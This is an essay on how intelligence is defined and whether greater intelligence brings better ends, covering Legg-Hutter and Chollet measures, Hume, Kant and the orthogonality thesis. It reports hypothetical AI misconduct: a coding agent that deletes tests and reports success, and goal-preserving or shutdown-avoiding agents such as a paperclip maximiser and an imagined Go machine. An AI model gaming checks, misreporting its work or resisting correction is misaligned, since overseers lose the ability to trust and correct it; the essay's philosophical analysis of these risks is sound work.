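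The theory builds on the old definition of intelligence as adaptation to the environment, which *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* still uses. But the tyrant's family may adapt very well and prosper for generations at everyone else's expense, so Sternberg has to add the moral premise that humanity's adaptation is what matters. That premise may well be right, but rising test scores and emissions don't establish it. Very intelligent governments can fail to cut emissions if each gains by leaving the work to the others.

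Critics have concentrated on the evidence for Sternberg's earlier theory, which divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. The theory's proponents claim that practical intelligence is distinct from *g* and predicts success at least as well. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003), Linda Gottfredson argued that this claim rested on a few poorly documented studies in five occupations, and that Sternberg and his colleagues had reported their results selectively and ignored much of the evidence for the importance of *g*. Sternberg published a reply defending his research programme.

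Sternberg's 2002 summary of that programme includes results that critics can use. When 326 American high-school students took 12 short tests, analytical, creative and practical ability came out as separate and uncorrelated. But Sternberg attributes the lack of correlation to the essays among the tests, and says that the multiple-choice tests correlated substantially with one another, as one would expect if *g* contributed to all of them. When 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain took only the multiple-choice part, the best-fitting model had three correlated abilities. This result is weaker evidence against *g* than it looks, because three positive correlations are usually compatible with a general factor behind all three abilities, by the same arithmetic that recovered the loadings for vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic.

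Neither side's evidence is relevant to whether intelligence includes good ends. In a study of Russian families that Sternberg also cites, adults taking the practical test answered questions about how to protect their savings, deal with a broken purchase, find medical help and manage a salary bonus. If Sternberg is right about all three abilities, people have more kinds of ability than *g* captures, but the tyrant might still have all of them.

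### Dewey on revising ends

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that intelligence leads to better ends through inquiry. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people cannot sensibly judge an end apart from the means it requires. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and people then build houses and burn them down whenever they want roast pork. Dewey pointed out that this would not be absurd if an end had its value regardless of the means.

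On his view, an intelligent person treats an aim as a hypothesis. They find out what they would have to give up for it and what else it would bring about, and they often end up wanting something different. In Terman's tests, by contrast, the examiner supplies the goal and the child has to keep to it.

The tyrant can revise his ends too. He may learn that holding a rebellious province costs more than its taxes bring in, and settle for an annual tribute. The people of the province may be better off, but he considered only his own costs.

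Dewey could also reply, as he argued in *Democracy and Education* (1916), that when a society divides people into masters and slaves and stops them from freely sharing their experience, the experience of both groups loses meaning. A ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news, for example, will hear less of it and so know less about what his aims lead to. This plausibly describes many real tyrants, but a tyrant who kept a few honest informers could avoid much of the damage.

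### Evolved values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues on biological grounds that intelligence produced by evolution is "inherently value-laden", even before anyone reasons about ends. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. A living thing must keep taking in food and energy or it dies, so natural selection favoured organisms with internal signals that steer them away from danger in time. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. What an organism notices and learns then depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

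Heylighen thinks no real intelligence could do without such preferences, because there is too much to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that tried to describe the world neutrally and evaluate every option afterwards would never act, so an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant.

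This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some values, but those values don't have to be good. A general who wants to win a war notices bridges and supply lines, whether or not the war is just. In Heylighen's account, "good" mostly means good for the organism's survival and reproduction. Tyrants fit this theory well, since he says that natural selection promotes selfishness and uses the evolved drive for dominance to explain the power struggles of would-be Roman emperors, medieval kings and modern dictators.

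Heylighen believes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack any such drive but absorb human values from the texts they learn from. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a condemnation, because that is what people usually write. He therefore denies that these models are subject to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But by the same process, a model that learned only from a tyrant's propaganda would absorb the tyrant's values. Heylighen also accepts that criminals can give models harmful goals, so developers have to train the models to refuse.

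### Wisdom as a check on optimisation

Sternberg eventually combined intelligence with concern for the common good, but Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes separating them when designing AI systems: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." He imagines a user telling a coding agent to clean up a software project. The agent deletes the tests that would have exposed faults in the code and reports success. Chang regards the agent as intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but not wise enough to see what it shouldn't destroy. He wants a separate layer that determines, before the system acts, how far ahead to consider consequences, which people's interests to consider, and which losses would be irreversible.

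Chang considers the objection that wisdom is only more intelligence, since a clever enough agent would think about these things anyway to achieve its goal. He answers that an agent with a fixed objective doesn't gain the authority to question that objective by pursuing it harder. This is persuasive if the objective really is fixed. He also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but anyone who thinks enough intelligence brings wisdom already rejects that thesis. Finally, he points out that faults such as flattering users have persisted as models have become much more capable. That shows only that greater capability hasn't removed these faults yet, and he concedes that smarter systems do, on average, handle long-term consequences and affected parties better.

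The tyrant could answer all three of the layer's questions. He might plan a century ahead for his dynasty, list every group his policies affect, and avoid ruining farmland he can't restore. Chang lets a system set aside one of these considerations only if it records and justifies the decision. He acknowledges that the layer can't replace human moral judgement. A different part of his design would have to stop the tyrant. It checks whether an action is morally admissible "under legitimate governance" and refers hard cases to human beings. In the tyrant's own country, the officials who receive those cases would presumably work for him.

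### What to call the tyrant

Someone who accepts adaptive intelligence can still insist that the tyrant is unintelligent and that English speakers should change how they use "intelligent". They would then need another word for his ability to find informers, see through plots and recover from setbacks, because these abilities make him dangerous. English has "cunning" and "clever", and Chewa has *-chenjela*. But whichever word they chose would mean what "intelligent" means to people who consider intelligence morally neutral.

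The change would make people less likely to admire the tyrant for his mind, but it would also create a risk of misunderstanding. Suppose a spy tells the resistance that the tyrant is unintelligent, meaning that he cares nothing for the common good. If the resistance takes the word in its ordinary sense, it will underestimate his ability.

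## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

Most AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. The resistance needs to know how likely the tyrant is to get what he wants, and this sense of the word would help them find out. The researchers use "agent" for anything that takes in information and acts on it to pursue goals, so a chess program and a tyrant are both agents.

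### Whose goals?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common, including Binet's, Wechsler's and Sternberg's "successful intelligence". They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They noticed that definitions that mention success imply a goal but don't specify it. The "wide range" excludes specialists such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

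The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar definition. In a lecture quoted in a 2021 message to the Humanist Discussion Group, he said that AI had borrowed a definition of human intelligence from the 1950s, on which people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Perceiving, learning and thinking matter because they contribute to acting successfully. In a 2019 essay, excerpted in the blog post *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times*, he calls machines "beneficial", rather than intelligent, to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. The two definitions differ only in whose objectives count. Both refer to what an agent can be expected to achieve, so succeeding by luck doesn't make someone intelligent. Critics still object that defining intelligence by success equates it with power.

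Even so, it is hard to exclude the everyday meaning of "intelligence". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes Russell's remark that a machine might maximise superbly, with a very accurate model of the world, and still make decisions that an ordinary human would find "ineffably stupid", because its objective doesn't match human values. By Russell's own definition, this machine is highly intelligent. Melanie Mitchell, who debated Russell about the dangers of AI, held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean. A commentary on their debate, *stuart russell and melanie mitchell on munk debates*, argues from the shared root of "intelligence" and "logic" that something which relates to our words as we do is friendly. But understanding people's words doesn't make something friendly, since a confidence trickster understands his victims'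 words very well.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose it over "rationality", which carries more praise, because some philosophers use "rationality" for something "normatively thicker". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore very intelligent.

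Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might be very good at achieving its goals but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can greatly influence the world without being reasonable or good.

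He may not always have used the word this way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay about his later book, argues that the book also uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do most of the mental tasks humans can do, and to mean a single quantity of general mental effectiveness. Unlike skill at means-ends reasoning, the first of these could have moral content, since human mental tasks could include comforting the bereaved or giving sound moral advice.

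### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into two parts. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. They think only prediction has the same standard of success for everyone.

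Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting her true belief, but 0.8 by claiming to be certain of rain. This rule rewards overconfidence. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend scoring her by the logarithm of the probability instead. She then averages about −0.50 for saying 80 per cent, −0.54 for saying 90 per cent and minus infinity for claiming certainty, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The logarithm also gives the same total whether she forecasts rain and wind together or as two successive questions. Yudkowsky and Soares say no other rule has both advantages.

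Steering has no such rule because its destination is what they call a free parameter. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and Bob loves pineapple, ending up with pineapple means Alice steered badly and Bob steered well. Nobody can judge how well either of them steered without knowing what they wanted. Some steering skills, like driving, are useful for any destination, but improving them doesn't determine which destination to choose.

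Prediction may be less independent of human choices than this suggests. The logarithm determines how to score a forecast, but someone still has to choose which forecasts to ask for. One forecaster might be better at predicting the weather and another at predicting epidemics, so ranking them overall requires deciding how many questions of each kind to ask. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that good prediction involves steering. For example, a physicist halfway through building an experiment may find she needs stronger magnets and have to change her plans to get them.

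They don't insist on the word "intelligence" and are happy for other people to define it differently, since "words are just words". *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* complains that English has no standard word for general, real-world mental competence that doesn't also bring to mind stereotypes about nerds.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula, which gives an agent's intelligence, Υ, as a single number:

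Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that it never exceed 1.
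- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps to the limit on rewards.

V is an *expected* reward because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks you, "Yes or no?" Whenever you say yes, you get the note. At the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but you don't know that the man will shoot you if you say it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, which Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck".

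The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that, on average, apply Occam's razor well.

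For example, suppose two simulated hospital wards reward an agent for curing patients. On the routine ward, everyone has the same infection. The shortest program that simulates this ward is one bit long, so the ward's weight is 1/2. On the changing ward, the illness varies and the shortest program is two bits long, so the weight is 1/4. Real programs would be much longer. Agent A is excellent at the routine, and agent B is better at adapting. The agents do equally well in every other environment, so only the wards affect their ranking.

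| | Reward on routine ward | Reward on changing ward | Score | Score if the weights are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

Agent A's score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.50, which puts it ahead of agent B.

### Patients cured and patients poisoned

Suppose that both wards reward an agent for poisoning patients instead of curing them. If the new programs are the same length as the old ones, and agent A is as successful at poisoning as it was at curing, its score is still 0.50. The formula does not distinguish good goals from bad ones, so the measure is neutral in content.

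But agent A has to accept the new goal. A third agent that kept curing everyone would get almost no reward on the poisoning wards, however good a doctor it was. The formula measures its actions against the environment's goal, not its own. The child who built a tower with the boxes in Terman's test had the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would have judged the doctor by whether it achieved its own goal, just as they judge Alice by whether she gets pepperoni.

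A low score doesn't always mean incompetence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has a "twin sister" with the lowest, which needs just as much skill but uses it to avoid rewards. Legg and Hutter allow for such agents when they call random behaviour the least intelligent kind, at least among agents that aren't trying to do badly.

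### How far the ranking depends on the weights

Swapping the two wards' weights puts agent B ahead, 0.55 to 0.325, although neither agent has changed. Choosing a different reference machine can swap the weights, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A machine with a built-in command for varying the illness might need one bit for the changing ward and two for the routine one.

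Any general-purpose computer can run a translation program that makes it imitate another, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program. That addition matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long file. But each bit of difference halves or doubles an environment's weight, so a translator of only ten bits could change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, a change of one bit for each ward was enough to reverse the ranking.

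Leike and Hutter prove how bad this can get, using a slightly more general version of the measure. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible if it and the measure use the same reference machine. They show how to rig the measure against it:

1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Construct an environment in which that action leads to "hell", meaning no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to "heaven", meaning full reward forever.
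3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99. The 0.99 can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

They also prove that any agent a computer could run can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently stops rewarding the agent as soon as it departs from its usual behaviour. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing counts as almost maximally intelligent.

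Even without rigging, the weights heavily favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those of 100 bits or fewer. If simulating a realistic hospital took a 1,000-bit program, that environment's weight would be about 10^(−301). Curing patients there would have practically no direct effect on an agent's score.

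### A convention or a value judgement?

Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid the cultural choices that go into an IQ test, so they based their measure on computation, which doesn't belong to any culture. They called it objective and said it didn't depend on "any subjective criteria". But in the same discussion, they acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, and that nobody had found an elegant solution. Eight years later, Hutter and Leike described the measure as "entirely subjective".

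The choice of reference machine can change which agent comes first, just as deciding whether vocabulary or puzzles should count double can change whether Ana or Ben scores higher. It therefore differs from the choice between miles and kilometres, which nobody would call a value judgement and which never changes which of two roads is longer.

Still, a choice can affect a ranking without expressing a view about what is worth achieving. Someone who picks the simplest machine may not know which environments it favours. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tested a practical version of the measure and got qualitatively the same results after minor changes to one simple reference machine. It is reasonable to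 call the choice a convention in such cases.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, which seems fair for a machine built to give a high intelligence score to an agent that does nothing. But they can't say exactly what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural ones by how easily machines imitate one another, and found that his method had no solution. Another approach is to require that a machine and a standard one can imitate each other using short translators, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

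When two reasonable machines rank agents differently, someone has to choose between the rankings. If a hospital prefers the machine that favours changing wards because its own patients vary a great deal, it is judging which successes matter. That is a value judgement in Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's broad sense. A mathematician might prefer the same machine because its instructions are simpler, which is a reason about good theory rather than good outcomes. So the measure isn't fully neutral in the measurement sense, but whether it includes a value judgement about outcomes depends on why people choose a particular machine. Even the hospital's judgement wouldn't make *intelligence* a moral quality, because a poisoner could prefer changing wards for the same reason.

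The problem rarely arises in practice, because nobody can calculate the score. No program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left the test for later. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, part of a textbook on AI safety, says their informal definition isn't specific enough to use either, and asks, "Which goals?" The formula covers every goal that a computer can represent, within the limit on rewards, but an actual test has to choose a sample.

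### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence only by skill at particular tasks, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, and probably could have learned much else, but a chess program may be incapable of learning anything.

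His full formula is long, but for each task it comes roughly to this:

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how much the solution differs from what the system could produce from its training and built-in knowledge alone. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks.

Suppose two systems learn to diagnose a disease and both reach a skill of 0.9. For both, the task has a value of 1, the difficulty is 0.8, and prior knowledge is 0.1. If the first system needs 0.3 units of experience, it scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.8. If the second needs 0.8 units, it scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.8. They are equally good at diagnosis, but the first is more than twice as intelligent by this measure.

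The two definitions lead to very different ratings of an imaginary machine that looks up its answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter would count it as highly intelligent if the answers worked in enough environments, and say they "simply do not care" whether it is efficient. Chollet would rate it very low because it can do everything from the start and so has nothing to learn. CeSIA prefers to focus on what systems can do, since a system that can plan and deceive may be dangerous however it got those abilities.

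Chollet is more open than Legg and Hutter about the choices in his definition. He calls the value of each task part of a "subjective frame of reference", so his measure depends on values by design. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience. An evaluator can add moral content by choosing these values, but the formula doesn't require it. Poisoning is part of human experience, so a system that quickly learned to poison people would get credit for it unless the evaluator set the value of that task to zero.

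He also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made of puzzles with coloured grids. It is meant to rely only on knowledge that people have from infancy, such as object persistence, the idea that agents have goals, and basic counting and geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The paper also notes that Chollet's definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Chollet assumes that the system tries to become skilled at the task, and says he doesn't attempt to model why.

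### Discovering better goals

An agent can't get credit for finding better goals under a definition that takes goals as given. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) starts from Legg and Hutter's definition to show what is wrong with it. Suppose an agent earning a high reward on the poisoning wards realises that what it is doing is dreadful, and stops. Its score would fall, even though many people would consider stopping the most intelligent thing it has ever done.

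Legg and Hutter can partly answer this. They say their agent's goal is fixed only "in a sense", because the agent always seeks reward but has to find out what brings it. An agent that earns rewards for keeping people healthy might begin by treating infections and later discover that vaccination works better. It scores higher on their formula for finding this better intermediate goal. Bostrom similarly expects intelligent agents to change their intermediate goals whenever they learn something useful. Under these definitions, though, an agent doesn't count as more intelligent for adopting a better *final* goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Whether intelligent agents would change their final goals is a separate question about motivation, not about how to define intelligence.

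There is a good reason not to let agents choose the goals they are judged on. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent in complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. Similarly, an agent free to choose its goals could choose ones it had already achieved.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of this problem using Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee, and the fox refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares call this behaviour inefficient, because if he wanted the grapes he should have paid, and if he didn't he shouldn't have wasted energy jumping. But another fox might behave in exactly the same way because, after jumping, he learned that the grapes were a hungry neighbour's only food.

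A defender of the goal-based definition can say that the second fox always cared about his neighbour and has only learned a new fact, so his final goals haven't changed. This is probably true of many apparent discoveries of better goals. A fox who never cared about his neighbours and now does is a harder case. Anyone who counts this change as intelligence, rather than a change of taste, has to explain why the new goal is better. If the explanation is that caring about others is good, the definition has moral content and is no longer a definition of instrumental intelligence.

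The definition could instead give credit for how an agent revises its goals, for example by learning more about their consequences and removing contradictions. This is close to Dewey's view of inquiry, and it doesn't require a list of good goals. But the tyrant could pass that test too, by deciding after careful study that tribute from the rebellious province suits him better than occupying it.

Another option is to give the agent the goal of finding out what is most worth doing and then doing it. This would fit Legg and Hutter's formula without changing the mathematics. But the environment would have to reward good answers, so whoever programmed it would have to decide what was worth doing before the agent began.

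## Whether greater intelligence would bring better ends

Some people hope that education will make a selfish child kinder as well as cleverer. Similarly, some hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is worth doing and start doing it, whatever goal its developers gave it. Philosophers argued about whether reasoning can reveal what is worth doing and motivate someone to do it long before computers existed, and much of the argument about AI still follows Hume and Kant.

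### Hume and Kant on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. People use reason to discover what causes what, but Hume thought this knowledge could not influence anyone indifferent to both the cause and the effect. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

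Hume thought that a passion such as anger can't be false because it doesn't represent anything, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall doesn't. He therefore denied that it goes against reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Reason can still correct a desire that rests on a mistake. Someone who wants a fruit because she expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it when she learns that it isn't, and someone who takes a bitter medicine will stop when he learns that it doesn't work. Greater intelligence would remove many bad desires in this way, but a desire that involved no mistake would remain however much the person thought.

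Many people feel that they have reasoned their way to being fairer or kinder. Hume explained this by saying that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, a moral argument can change someone only if they already care a little about others.

Kant thought that moral laws come from reason and therefore hold for every rational being. The command not to lie would apply to a machine that was rational in his sense. He identified the will with practical reason, and held that a being with a perfectly good will would do what it recognised through reason as good, without needing commands.

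But Kant did not think that understanding the moral law guarantees that people will obey it. People also respond to inclinations, so they can know that an action is good and still follow a contrary principle. When the philosopher Johann Georg Sulzer asked him why moral teaching achieves so little even when people find it rationally convincing, Kant blamed the teachers for mixing in other incentives. He thought the pure idea of duty moves people more powerfully than anything else, and that even fairly young children feel this. But he was describing human motivation, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to it. His theory implies that a clever machine would have duties, but doesn't show that the machine would care about them.

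### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom applied to machines the view that intelligence and aims are separate. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". It treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes along which possible agents can vary freely.

The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such a machine wouldn't hate the people who built it, but it might turn them and the rest of the Earth into paperclips because it could use the atoms.

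"More or less" allows for a few exceptions unrelated to morality. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom was describing what is logically possible, and he added in a footnote that giving a superintelligent AI some chosen goal might still be difficult in practice. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the thesis implies an AI which turned out unkind wouldn't automatically correct itself, but also that people could build a kind one, so the thesis isn't pessimistic in itself.

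The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view well, but Bostrom denied that it depends on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate people without any desire, a very intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might never acquire them. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it resembles a belief or a desire.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining aliens who credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would do research, build factories and keep ourselves fed. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reach the same answers to the same factual questions about which plan produces the most paperclips.

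This is a convincing argument that an intelligent agent could plan how to make paperclips, but a less convincing one that it would keep wanting to. Someone the aliens pay to make paperclips never has to believe that they matter, whereas the AI has to go on wanting them however much it learns. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form of his thesis would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed a mental defect to stop it from realising that its goal was pointless.

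### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom and others have a more specific argument that an intelligent agent would usually keep its final goal.

1. An agent compares its options by how well each one serves its present final goal.
2. Adopting a different final goal is one of these options.
3. An agent that adopts a different goal will work towards the new goal from then on.
4. This will usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
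5. The agent will therefore usually decline to change its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, so if it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. The same reasoning applies to good goals. In Yudkowsky's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them if he took it.

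Sometimes, however, an agent can serve its current goals by changing them. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Häggström describes a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, but if it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The maximiser obeys and rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. In both cases the agent judges the change by its old goal, so the new one need not be morally better.

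The argument's first step doesn't fit people very well. Someone who doesn't like children may still decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. An AI's goals might also drift if they were vague or conflicting, so the argument is most convincing for an agent that starts with one clear final goal.

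### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis in arguments about human extinction. The usual argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true if interpreted charitably, but that the two claims concern different kinds of intelligence.

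1. For an AI to escape human control, it would need general intelligence, which is the human kind and covers nearly every subject.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.
3. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given.
4. The argument for extinction therefore uses "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

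Defenders could try to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout their argument. But chess and Go programs already play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they deal only with what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it runs on electricity and that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow an order, and a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. They regard the ability to reconsider the problem itself as part of general intelligence.

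Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or conclude that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent or kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet these people seem to suppose that it could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out that bank robbery is relevant to Go would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

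This is a good objection to anyone who imagines a machine that understands banks, bribes and electricity but not promises. It works less well against the orthogonality thesis, which is about an agent's goals rather than the thoughts it can have. Müller and Cannon consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They reply that anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it, and they doubt that a superintelligent AI with no motivation at all would be a threat. But a machine without moral motivation can still be highly motivated to do other things, such as win at Go.

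### Considering a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström replies that the whole argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because robbing the bank, studying the opponent's psychology and even thinking about ethics could all help a machine to win. He distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true.

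A superintelligent Go machine would have weak access to every moral claim on Müller and Cannon's list, because humans can consider those claims and the machine can consider anything humans can. Strong access is different because greater intelligence makes people less likely to accept false claims. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but won't conclude that it is.

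One claim on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström argues that to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go". If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, the killing would have zero utility, so the machine would be right to reject the claim.

This part of his reply is weak because it changes the subject to winning games of Go. Müller and Cannon later explained that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, the balance of pleasure over pain, and the machine could hardly deny that killing everyone would affect that balance.

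Häggström's better answer for this case is to replace "negative utility" with something that doesn't refer to the machine's goal, such as a reduction in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine can then agree that killing everyone would have this effect and still not care, because its goal is to win at Go.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch" all along, rather than simply to maximise paperclips. But this makes it true by definition that a real paperclip maximiser never adopts a worthier goal. Häggström later admitted that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what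 he was defending.

He also concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. This is the claim that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He is sceptical of this claim, but argues that uncertainty about it only reduces the risk from AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. A one in four chance that it is true would then lower the overall risk to 7.5 per cent.

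Even that reduction assumes that an objectively good AI would want humans to survive, and it might not. In a later book, Bostrom considered what would happen if the right thing to do were to maximize pleasure. A superintelligent AI that acted on this might convert all available matter, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Müller and Cannon also mention the possibility that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

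### Knowing what is right and not caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis while granting that intelligence and moral reasoning may well develop together. A superintelligent AI might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, that goal gives it no reason to adopt the goals it recommends in those papers.

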